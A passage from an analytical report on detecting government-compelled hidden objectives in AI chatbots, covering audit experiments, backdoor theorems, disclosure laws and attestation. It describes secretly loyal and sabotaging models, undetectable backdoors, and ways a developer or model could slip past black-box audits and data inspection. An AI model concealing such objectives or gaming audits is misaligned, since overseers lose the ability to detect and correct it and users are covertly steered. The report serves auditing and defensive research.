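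MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from one source do, and the measured difference should be close to zero. The tester can estimate how large a difference chance produces by pooling the answers, repeatedly splitting them at random into two groups, and recalculating the difference each time. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the tester concludes that the models differ, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

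With about ten answers per prompt, this kind of test detected alterations such as fine-tuning and compressed weights 77.4% of the time in the median case. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 gave answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had published.

The 11 companies may have had innocent reasons for changing Llama. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, which changes its answers slightly. The test detects only that something is different, so the tester has to investigate what changed.

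Outsiders who audit a downloaded model and apply the results to the hosted service can also be wrong if the two versions differ. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's hosted version might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. It used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that one, and checked its setup by reproducing the company's scores on two benchmarks. That was a sensible way to check for errors, but two models with the same mathematics scores can still differ greatly on politics.

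The statistical test can also miss a change that appears only in certain conversations. Suppose the interior ministry from the first section had a company alter only its chatbot's answers about the protest movement. If none of the tester's prompts mentioned the movement, the two sets of answers would match however many the tester collected. Even with the right prompt, the tester would need about 3,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that appeared in one answer in 1,000, and the test would probably not detect a change from one odd answer among 3,000.

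Only the developers have the weights of the best-known hosted models, including Claude and ChatGPT, so outsiders have no reference copy. Customers can instead save old answers and compare new ones with them. Chen, Zaharia and Zou made a similar comparison with GPT-4 in 2023 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. This showed that the model had changed, which OpenAI's customers could not have learned from its name.

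But developers often change their models for ordinary reasons, so a test that compares a model's new answers with its old ones would flag every update. It would also miss anything that was there from the start, such as Fable 5's hidden restriction on AI researchers.

A perfect match with a reference copy shows only that the company is serving the published model, which may itself be dishonest. An exact copy of DeepSeek-R1 would pass and still give false answers about Tiananmen Square.

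### Why the answers do not reveal the cause

If testers found a chatbot discouraging people from joining the protest movement, that behavior would have at least four possible explanations, and the chatbot's answers might be the same under all of them.

| Explanation | Closest known example | Evidence that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| A secret order | None publicly known for an AI model | The order itself, or testimony from staff |
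| The company guessed what officials wanted | TOM-Skype's keyword lists, probably | Internal guidelines and training examples |
| The training text was already slanted | American models' answers in Chinese | The text, and tests of the model before post-training |
| An accident of training | Grok 4, and perhaps DeepSeek's insecure code | Records of the model's reasoning, or a repeat of the training |

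Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why more testing of the same kind would not help. To compare a secret order with a company's own caution, it gives:

P(order | answers) / P(caution | answers) = [P(order) / P(caution)] × [P(answers | order) / P(answers | caution)]

The last fraction compares how likely the answers are under each explanation. If a government order and a company's caution would produce the same slant, the fraction is 1 and the testers' odds do not change. Collecting more answers would make the testers more certain that the slant exists, but it would not help them determine the cause.

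Casademunt and colleagues showed that the models they tested had learned the correct facts, because the models stated them when the researchers changed the prompt. CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek's published weights, which ruled out a filter on DeepSeek's servers as the explanation for its results. But these findings don't distinguish a model trained under a secret order from one trained by a nervous company, since either model could have learned the facts and still leave them out of its answers.

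Testers could learn more from timing. If a chatbot's answers about the movement changed in the week after its developer met ministry officials, while the answers of rival chatbots in other countries stayed the same, an order or a private request would be a more likely explanation. To notice this, testers would need to have asked the chatbot about the movement every week before the meeting, and to know that the meeting took place.

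## Laboratory audits of planted objectives, and what testing can prove

Tests of deployed models can show that an answer is slanted, but rarely why. Researchers can avoid that problem by planting the cause themselves. In a blind audit, or auditing game, one team trains a model with a hidden objective, and others who know nothing about it try to find it. Auditors have found the objective in many of these games, though mostly when they could search the training data or when the model did little to conceal it. Auditors who could only question the model nearly always failed to detect a narrow loyalty to one politician.

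### The first audits of a hidden motive

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) established the format for these audits in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave four teams a version of Anthropic's Claude with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes and asking for tips. Each team had to find the single motive behind these habits, which was to exploit what the model believed were known errors in the reward model, the automated grader that scores answers during training.

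Three of the four teams found the model's planted objective. Those three could examine the weights and search the training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. The successful teams searched the data, tried unusual prompts and used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts. But four teams is a very small sample, and the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which it needed more.

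Later experiments with AI auditors suggest that the data mattered most. An AI agent can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with a full set of tools won 13% of its games. The rate rose to 42% when researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, which probably inflated both figures.

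In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) concluded that access to the training data had been crucial to earlier successful audits. Sparse autoencoders had helped the AI auditors only when researchers built them from text that included the documents that gave the model its motive, so a supposedly white-box tool was partly another way of searching the data.

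The same researchers built a tool that needs only the weights and some ordinary text. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two modified copies of the model under audit. The first, V, turns a snapshot of internal activity, h, into a written description. The second, R, tries to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. Training reduces the average error between the two:

E‖h − R(V(h))‖²

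Leaving important information out of a description increases the error, so training pushes V to include it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), AI auditors without access to the training data found the motive 12 to 15% of the time with this tool, and less than 3% of the time with other tools.

That is real progress, but an auditor who wins one game in seven or eight still has to pick out the right report from many wrong ones. The descriptions sometimes contain invented details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer of the same model never mentioned the reward model.

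### Newer audits of many models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) tested AI auditors on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. This rule is generous because a real auditor with ten theories about a model would have to prove one.

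| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits won |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, a program that probes models automatically | 30.9% |
| A tool that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Many openings for the model's answer, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Many conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many passages of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

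The three best tools are all black-box. One model responded to Anthropic researchers only with praise. Having it write the user's messages exposed this behaviour, because the users it invented kept saying they worked at Anthropic. Agents with this tool identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model, while agents with ordinary chat rarely did. This is encouraging because the agents did not know beforehand what triggered the behaviour.

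White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and lowered it by almost four percentage points on the group most resistant to questioning. The average success rate across all tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group to 22.2% on the hardest. So success rates depend heavily on how the researchers made the models, and nobody knows which group a real compelled model would resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues had also tuned their tools on models with six of the behaviours, including the preference for Russia.

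The safety group Redwood Research has since found a way to make the same models' hidden behaviour easier to detect. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained a fresh copy of the underlying model on an audited model's answers to ordinary requests, then questioned the copy. Under the most direct questioning, about 22% of the originals' answers revealed the behaviour on average, compared with 65% of the copies' answers at the stage of training when the rate peaked. An AI auditor that read three random answers could identify at least the topic of the behaviour 78% of the time from a copy, compared with 38% from an original.

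Most of the gain disappeared when the copy started from a different base model, so an auditor using this method needs an earlier version of the same model. For a closed model, only the developer has one. The gain was also much smaller for a group of models that seemed to have lost the ability to describe their own behaviour.

Anthropic also audits its own models before release, and Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a lighter version of that audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A researcher had two hours to classify five models, three of which had learned to sabotage the company's work. He classified all five correctly, using about 2,100 conversations that an automated agent had held with the models.

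The agent's report and scores identified only one of the three saboteurs. The evidence against the other two was in individual conversations, and averaging obscured it, so a person had to read the worst conversations. These saboteurs had also not learned to hide, and some wrote that they meant to do harm, whereas a ministry would presumably want a model that concealed its objective.

### A narrow loyalty to one politician

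*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, by Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger, reports the experiment closest to a compelled loyalty. It used Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, each secretly loyal to the same politician. The models encouraged users who held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician, but behaved like normal assistants with everyone else. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the condition, at all three sizes, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

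Lamerton and Roger then varied how much the auditor knew.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Detection by the fixed methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the activation condition | 0% |
| 4 | As level 2, plus the principal | 0 to 17% |
| 5 | The principal and the activation condition | Not a search, only a check on a known loyalty |

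The auditor used five fixed methods: asking the model directly, beginning its answer for it, beginning its private notes for it, having it continue plain text, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level. Finding no detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%, so a single zero proves little. But across the three models, all 45 sets of answers at the first three levels had no detections.

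The most striking result is that auditors had no success at level 3, where they knew what kind of user would set off the loyalty but not whom it served. Even Petri, which can play the part of such a user, failed at that level. Knowing the principal helped a little, but eight of the 15 combinations of method and model still found nothing. The 17% was five of 30 answers from the middle-sized model under direct questioning.

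At level 5, Petri brought out the loyalty in 40 to 50% of its audits. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits even before loyalty training, because it went along with extreme requests. To separate loyalty from general bad behaviour, the researchers repeated the tests with the names of four other politicians. The fixed methods got loyal answers from the middle-sized model 18% of the time for the real principal and 4 to 8% for the others.

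False confessions were another difficulty, because models under pressure to admit a secret often make one up. An AI judge marked 106 answers as evidence of the loyalty, and the researchers rejected 35 after reading them.

An auditor looking for a government-compelled objective would probably start at about level 4, already suspecting a particular state, but these detection rates suggest that this helps only modestly. In January 2026, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* included a guess that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty in the models of the time. That guess now looks too optimistic for narrow loyalties, but it may still be right for broad ones, which would show up more often in a model's behavior.

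### Inspecting the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success when they examined the training data. An AI monitor given no information about the loyalty rated 100 random training conversations from each of three mixtures for how concerning they were. In the mixture where one conversation in eight was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated conversations were poisoned. The figure was three of five in the one-in-16 mixture and one of three in the one-in-32 mixture.

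These counts are very small. A random hundred conversations from the three mixtures would contain, on average, about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the poisoned conversations. Still, one genuine hit is enough to start an investigation, and none of the fixed black-box methods produced one when the principal was unknown.

The poisoned conversations were also blatant, since they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. Subtler data could escape detection, as it did in the Phantom Transfer attack. Prasanna and colleagues removed every training example that visibly showed an audited model's behaviour, but their copies of the model revealed it about as often as before.

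### How many conversations a test needs

Suppose that each random test conversation reveals a hidden behaviour with probability q. The chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95%, the tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

where the approximation holds for small q. Now take an activation condition that one conversation in 100,000 meets, and the 70% activation rate from the experiment above. Then q is 0.7/100,000, or 0.000007, and the tester needs about 430,000 conversations.

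A well-funded auditor could have AI agents hold 430,000 conversations, but noticing the behaviour would be harder, because only about three of them would show it. If a monitor wrongly flagged one normal conversation in 1,000, those three would be mixed in with about 430 false alarms. If it also missed the behaviour half the time, the auditor would need 860,000 conversations to have the same chance of catching it.

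The formula also works in reverse. If n random conversations turn up nothing, the tester can be 95% confident that q is below about 3/n. A clean audit of 2,100 random conversations would rule out only behaviours that appear in more than one in 700 conversations.

Auditors can also target their conversations instead of choosing them at random. An auditor who knew both the principal and the condition, and could write conversations that met the condition as well as the researchers' did, would need only three to have at least a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour with a 70% activation rate. An auditor who knows neither can test combinations. With 50 possible principals, 1,000 possible conditions and 20 audits for each pair, this would take a million audits. Knowing the principal reduces the number to 20,000, though the true condition still has to be on the list. Lamerton and Roger think a brute-force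 search of even a moderately broad list would cost too much, and suggest starting with the most likely candidates.

The same calculation gives better odds to people inspecting training data. If 250 examples in a million were poisoned and recognisable, an inspector would need to read about 12,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one, and an AI monitor could read all one million.

### What the undetectability theorems prove

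All of this assumes that a tester might eventually find an input that activates the backdoor. A backdoor's maker can prevent this by designing it so that only someone with a secret key can produce such an input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, proves that such backdoors can exist.

A backdoored model M* is undetectable if no practical test can tell it from an honest model M. For every test T that a computer can run in a feasible time,

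|P(T accepts M) − P(T accepts M*)|

must be negligible, meaning that it shrinks towards zero extremely fast as the secret key gets longer. There are two main results:

- *Black-box:* a malicious trainer can give any model a backdoor that nobody can detect from inputs and outputs alone. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most of the internet's security already relies on.
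- *White-box:* for certain learning algorithms, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the auditor has the architecture, the weights and the training data. This also relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

In the white-box result, the trainer can use exactly the algorithm and data the client prescribes and tamper only with the random numbers the algorithm draws. A complete training record would therefore have to include the source of those numbers. If the auditor supplied them and could repeat the training exactly, the trainer would have nothing left to tamper with, but repeating the training of a commercial language model would be extremely expensive.

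The theorems are narrower than their titles might suggest, since they concern models that learn to label inputs, such as a program that approves or rejects loans. The white-box proof applies to algorithms far simpler than a modern language model, and nobody has shown that it extends to one. The black-box result doesn't guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from an auditor who can inspect the model's internals. The proofs show that a skilled trainer could build such a backdoor, but they don't show that ordinary poisoned data produces one.

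The need for a key also limits what a state could do with such a backdoor. The interior ministry in the first section wants its chatbot to discourage anyone who asks about the protest movement. Those users have no key, so ordinary questions must trigger the behaviour, and a tester can ask them too. The theorem fits better where the ministry can insert its own text into the model's input, for example by emailing someone whose AI agent reads their messages.

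There is also a theoretical result in the defender's favour. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a user can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without ever detecting it. Their method takes its inspiration from an older trick, which is easiest to see when the correct answers follow a linear rule f. To find f(x), the user picks a random r and calculates

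f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

To evaluate an input x, the user picks a random r and asks the model only about x + r and r. Each query looks random by itself, so an input crafted to trigger the backdoor never reaches the model. If the model is wrong on a small share ε of random inputs, the combined answer is wrong at most 2ε of the time. This guarantee holds however cleverly the backdoor was built, and the user doesn't need access to the weights.

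It does need the correct answers themselves to have a suitable structure, and answers about whether a protest is worth attending have none. A customer could try a rough imitation by rewording every message before the model sees it. That might break a secret phrase, but a loyalty that responds to meaning would survive because the rewording would keep the meaning.

### When the developer is under orders

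*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes three levels of protection. At the highest, a company audits its models, prevents anyone from swapping a deployed model for another, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. At the middle level, it lacks that record. At the lowest, it also can't reliably prevent swaps, and the note suggests that leading companies were probably in this position when it was written. A government order could put any company at the lowest level, however good its security.

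The table shows which methods would still be available to an outside auditor. The percentages come from different experiments and measure different things, so they are only a rough guide to which methods are worth having.

| Method | Laboratory result | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the training data | All three winning teams in 2025 could do it | The developer decides what to show | Usually unpublished |
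| Reading internal activity in words | 12 to 15% of games won without training data | Only with the developer's help | Anyone with the computing power can try |
| Questioning a copy trained on the model's answers | 65% of answers revealing, against 22% | Needs the developer's earlier version | Possible if the base model is public |
| Unusual prompt formats | Up to 58% of audits won | Often not on offer | Available to anyone |
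| Ordinary chat | 35.5% of audits won | Available, if testers get the same model as users | Available to anyone |

Searching the training data has the best record of finding planted objectives in laboratory audits, but it is also the method a developer can most easily defeat. The developer could hand over a copy of the data without the poisoned examples. A published checksum would reveal later edits to the dataset, but not whether the developer had also trained on other data. Outsiders could rely on the checksum only if an independent observer had watched the developer create it, and even then the law might stop the observer from reporting what they saw.

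A developer ordered to plant a hidden objective could also train its model to pass published audits, so outside auditors may need to keep some of their methods secret. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* suggests a similar precaution in case some of a company's own employees are attackers.

Customers have one defence they can run themselves. Banerjee and Aarne describe *AI control*, which aims to catch harmful behaviour as it happens, because nobody may ever be certain about a model. For example, a bank that buys a coding agent can have a different developer's model check everything the agent writes. This would catch obvious sabotage more easily than a slight political slant, and it does little for someone chatting with a model on their phone.

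### Reasons to expect better audits

The planted models are small and artificial, so hidden objectives in real systems could be harder or easier to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues note that a behaviour added by brief extra training may be easier to find than one spread more diffusely through a model. A larger model might also be better at concealing its objective. But the planted loyalty to the politician appeared less reliably in conversations Petri generated as it went than in the researchers' own tests, although they think an attacker with better data could make it more reliable.

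The auditors were not especially strong either. The agent in *AuditBench* ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and it sometimes saw the decisive clue but misread it. In one case, the summaries described a model that grew more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents mistook this for flattery. More capable agents should misread fewer such clues.

Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods on their models, and they encourage others to do so. They point to earlier work in which simple measurements of internal activity detected planted backdoors. Nobody yet knows whether the same measurements would detect a planted loyalty. Planting the loyalty took far more training examples than planting a simple backdoor, which should make it easier to find by inspecting the training data.

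Ordinary use tests a chatbot on far more conversations than any auditor can run. If people held 100 million conversations a day with it, a behaviour that appeared in seven conversations per million would show up 700 times a day. Most of those users would dismiss the odd answer, but some would save or share it. An auditor who collected such reports could work from real examples instead of searching at random.

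## Whether audits and disclosure rules could expose a compelled change

Searching a model's training data worked best in laboratory audits, but an outside auditor can do this only if the developer provides the data. New laws require AI companies to publish safety documents, and one requires an annual audit. These laws probably wouldn't expose a change that a company's own government had validly ordered it to hide. They could interfere more with a foreign government's order, because the American state laws make exceptions for American secrets but not for other countries' secrets.

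### One order inside one company

Suppose a US agency orders a California developer to retrain its chatbot to defend a military campaign and forbids the company to reveal the order. US law probably gives no agency that power, but the example shows what the disclosure rules would add.

The general counsel and the chief executive would learn of the order first. A few researchers would have to write the training examples and run the training. The people who test models before release might notice that answers about the war had changed, so managers would have to tell them about the order or invent another explanation. The order might come with rules like those for national security letters, which let a company tell its lawyers and the staff it needs in order to comply, but require those people to keep quiet too.

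The employees who write the public safety report and deal with auditors don't need to know about the order. If an auditor asked whether any government had influenced the model's training, the company could break the disclosure ban by telling the truth, lie, decline to answer, or send the auditor to someone who sincerely believes the answer is no. Many companies would probably choose the last option, because a careful auditor would record a refusal but would have nothing to record after an honest denial. Yahoo's chief executive kept the company's email scanner secret even from its security team.

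### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. "Catastrophic risk" covers a few dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that defends a war would rarely meet that definition, which also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government".

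The duty to report safety incidents would probably not expose the change either. It covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights that cause death or injury, but here the company authorised the change. It also covers some models that deceive their developer, but this developer knows about the hidden objective.

SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements is more promising. It covers statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, statements about whether they follow their own framework. A developer might violate the ban by promising in its framework to check for hidden loyalties, then reporting that it found none in a model it had altered. However, the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, which gives the company another reason to keep the report's writer uninformed. A court might not accept a good-faith defense if senior executives knew about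 the alteration.

The developer may also redact whatever it must to protect US national security or "to comply with any federal or state law". It must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract could override it.

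None of these exceptions mentions foreign law. If Britain had ordered the change, the company could not redact a document merely because a British minister required silence. It might have to break either British or California law, but only if California required it to disclose the change. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which a large developer could easily afford.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that the governor signed in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended text has the same redaction clause and exclusion for federal activity (New York State Legislature, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It does not require audits and has no section on whistleblowers. A new state office can add reporting requirements, so it could ask developers directly about hidden loyalties, but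 a valid federal secrecy duty would still override any requirement to answer.

Illinois' SB 315 is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audits begin in 2028. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

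But the auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's rules on frameworks and reports, a much narrower task than looking for hidden aims in a model. To protect national security, the developer can also forbid note-taking, make the auditor read documents on its premises and require confidentiality. The public and the state's officials receive a redacted report. So an auditor could see evidence of a secret order and be unable to tell anyone who might act on it.

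The Illinois law might still help because it requires the audit report to describe the nature of the information the auditor reviewed. An auditor who could not see the training records might be able to say so there. Financial auditors do something similar when they decline to give an opinion because a company has withheld evidence.

### Europe's rules and the White House accord

The EU AI Act gives regulators more power to investigate directly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission can demand documents from them, test a model or appoint experts to test it. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but that exemption would not obviously cover a commercial chatbot with a hidden objective.

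The outcome is less clear if an EU member state issued the order, because the Act leaves national security to the member states. In 2020, in a case brought by Privacy International, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law still applies when a state makes telecoms companies give data to its intelligence agencies. The same reasoning might extend to an order to an AI developer, but this is unsettled.

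Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. The code lists harmful manipulation among the risks they must assess, so it comes closer than the American laws to covering a model that steers its users. But it also allows more secrecy than those laws do. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted safety report on each model, unless national security laws that apply to them require redactions. An American company could therefore withhold information from the AI Office that the US government had classified.

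The White House accord, dated 29 September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*), has the least legal force. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company has agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

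The accord also does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers might mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for a general endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments, so stricter rules would be good for her business, but her warning applies here because a developer could choose a scope that left out government requests.

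Stan also reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force behind these deadlines. The director is one of the two officials who issue section 702 directives, the orders most likely to require secret logging. There is no evidence that Clayton has influenced the choice of auditors, but with him as chair, customers have little reason to expect the audits to look for such directives.

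The table gives the likely result if a developer had both a duty to disclose and a duty to keep quiet, assuming the secrecy order is valid.

| Rule | Most relevant duty | Exception | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No false statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | US national security, other US laws, conflicting federal contracts | A US order prevails; a foreign one is no excuse |
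| New York RAISE Act | The same | US national security, other US laws | The same |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual outside audit from 2028 | Confidentiality terms and redactions | The auditor might learn of a US order but could not publish it |
| EU AI Act | Commission can demand documents and test models | Purely national security uses; member states' responsibilities | Unsettled for a member state's order; a foreign one is probably no excuse |
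| EU code of practice | Safety reports to the AI Office | Redactions required by national security laws | The secrecy order prevails |
| White House accord | Hire an outside auditor | None, but the whole accord is voluntary | The secrecy order prevails |

### Should governments do the testing?

Government testers can hold security clearances, so a company could show them things it must hide from a private auditor. The main candidates in the United States are CAISI, the NSA and agencies' own red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argue that these testers have good reason to look for AI systems' loyalties to a developer or a foreign state. But the testers belong to the executive branch, so they have no such reason to look for loyalties to its officials.

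Those officials also have a great deal of power over the companies. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers. The executive branch controls export licences for chips and enforces antitrust law. A company that wanted faster approval or a better contract might slant its model without being ordered to.

FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* calls evaluation "dual-use" because officials with enough access to check a model can also influence how it behaves. Fable 5's new classifier is a public and fairly harmless example, since Anthropic worked on it with the government before CAISI assessed it.

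FAI wants Congress to create its own evaluator, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The evaluator would test the models that government offices use, including ordinary commercial ones, and publish its results where possible. FAI thinks companies might welcome this because a company pressed by officials to plant a loyalty could truthfully reply that the evaluator would find it.

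That reply would be too confident for now, because in laboratory tests, auditors who could only question a model failed to find a narrow loyalty unless they knew whom it served. The GAO would know whom to suspect, but it would also need the training data, and intelligence agencies have often resisted its reviews.

The best argument for leaving the work to the executive branch is that no private body has comparable means. Intelligence agencies know how foreign services operate and can practise the same attacks. Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies are unlikely to fund good defences on market incentives alone, and that the US government is well placed to fill the gap. They want intelligence agency teams to test AI companies' security and private firms to test the models by trying to poison them.

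This argument is convincing for attacks by foreign states, which it mainly addresses, but it does not cover an order from the testers' own government. Governments are probably most useful for finding each other's influence, as when CAISI tested Chinese models, although they also have reasons to exaggerate what they find.

The US government's secrecy about its own reviews makes them harder to trust. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which a group of organisations sent to President Trump on 9 September 2026, argues that the confidential framework for reviewing new models must be made public. Without it, outsiders cannot tell whether the government tests for hidden loyalties.

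### What developers promise

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values it wants Claude to have. Under the constitution, Claude should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately, and should treat secrecy as a warning sign. Anthropic also says in the document that it has internal mechanisms to stop its own official channels from training or deploying Claude in harmful ways, and that it hopes to make these mechanisms easier for outsiders to trust.

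Audits and disclosure rules would matter more than Claude's values if the government ordered retraining, since retraining could change those values. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also gives the company's official processes the final say on correcting and overseeing Claude. If the chief executive and the lawyers had accepted an order, the change would come through those processes.

OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, bars its models from steering users to pursue an agenda of their own. In 2025 the company added a commitment to be open about significant changes to its models' behaviour, including those made because of local laws, especially if they could affect fundamental rights. An order to slant answers about a protest movement would clearly fall under this commitment, but a non-disclosure duty would stop the company from keeping it.

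Neither company's promise can override a valid order. Courts generally don't enforce a promise to do something illegal, and neither document is an ordinary contract with users. A company that kept repeating a promise it knew was false might face a claim for deceiving consumers, but it would argue that it had no legal alternative.

A promise can still help a company resist a government demand. An American developer could cite its published principles in a First Amendment challenge, as evidence that the government wanted to make it express views it rejects. Employees could cite the same principles if they refused to take part. Claude might also refuse, which would matter because AI agents now write most of Anthropic's code. But engineers could use a different model or write the training examples themselves, so a refusal would probably only delay the work.

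### Warrant canaries and whistleblowers

A *warrant canary* is a regular public statement that a company has received no secret order. If one arrives, the company stops making the statement so that readers can infer the order exists. Supporters argue that a government can more easily make a company keep quiet than make it lie. No American court has settled the question, and a judge could decide that dropping the statement on purpose reveals the order. Since 2015, Australia has banned people from revealing whether certain warrants for journalists' data exist, which rules out a canary for those warrants.

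A missing canary can also mislead people. In late 2016 the email service Riseup stopped updating its statement, and many users feared that the government had gained broad access to their mail. Riseup later explained that it had received two sealed warrants in criminal investigations, one of them about an extortion ring. An AI company could publish a more precise statement, such as that no government had required any change to the training of a particular model. But a court might regard dropping that statement as closer to an outright disclosure.

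Whistleblower laws offer limited help. The special protections in California and Illinois cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees must reasonably believe that the company has broken the AI safety law or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. They can report to state officials, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but these laws do not protect them if they go to the press. An engineer who helped slant a chatbot might not meet any of these conditions.

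These protections also restrict only the employer, so they wouldn't stop the federal government from acting against someone who reveals its secrets. Both states require large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel, but the reports go to officers and directors, some of whom would already know about the order. The channel would be more useful to an engineer who found the change and thought an intruder had made it.

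A better channel would let employees report to someone who can lawfully hear the secret but doesn't work for the agency that issued the order, such as a congressional intelligence committee. The channel would have to protect employees from prosecution as well as dismissal. The committee might still be unable to tell the public, but it could question the agency and cut its budget.

### Showing that everyone gets the same model

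If a developer publishes its weights, outsiders can keep a copy and test it for years, and a later order cannot alter that copy. But examining the weights would not reveal logging on the company's servers, and inspectors may miss a hidden loyalty that affects only a few situations. Publication also makes it easier to remove safeguards and harder to charge for access, so the leading American developers are unlikely to publish their best models to allow this testing.

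A developer could sign a checksum of each model version and add it to a public log that nobody can edit without leaving evidence. Such logs usually combine entries in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single value represents the whole log. To confirm that a version is listed among n entries, a user's device needs only about log₂ n values, or about 20 for a log of a million. Web browsers already rely on similar logs for the certificates that identify websites.

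A public log of model versions would make it hard to serve one suspect a specially trained copy, because the copy would either be missing from the log or appear there for everyone to see. The log would also need to cover system prompts and filters, which change often. It would not protect against an altered model that the company gives to everyone, and a user cannot tell remotely whether a server is running the listed version.

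Hardware can help with this last problem. Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of Apple's AI features, uses servers that measure their own software and sign the result, a process called *attestation*. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only servers with publicly logged software can read it. Apple publishes that software for researchers to inspect, and designed the system to keep no user data after answering. If a ministry wanted Apple to log requests secretly, Apple would normally have to list the altered software in the public log, where researchers could find it.

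Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the chips and runs the system that certifies them. A government might order Apple to certify a fake server. In 2025, academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel and AMD servers using equipment costing less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machines, which a hosting company under government orders would have.

Attestation is probably the best technical defence against secret logging. It is much weaker against a loyalty trained into the model, because it proves which model is running without showing what the model will do.

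### Auditors in several countries

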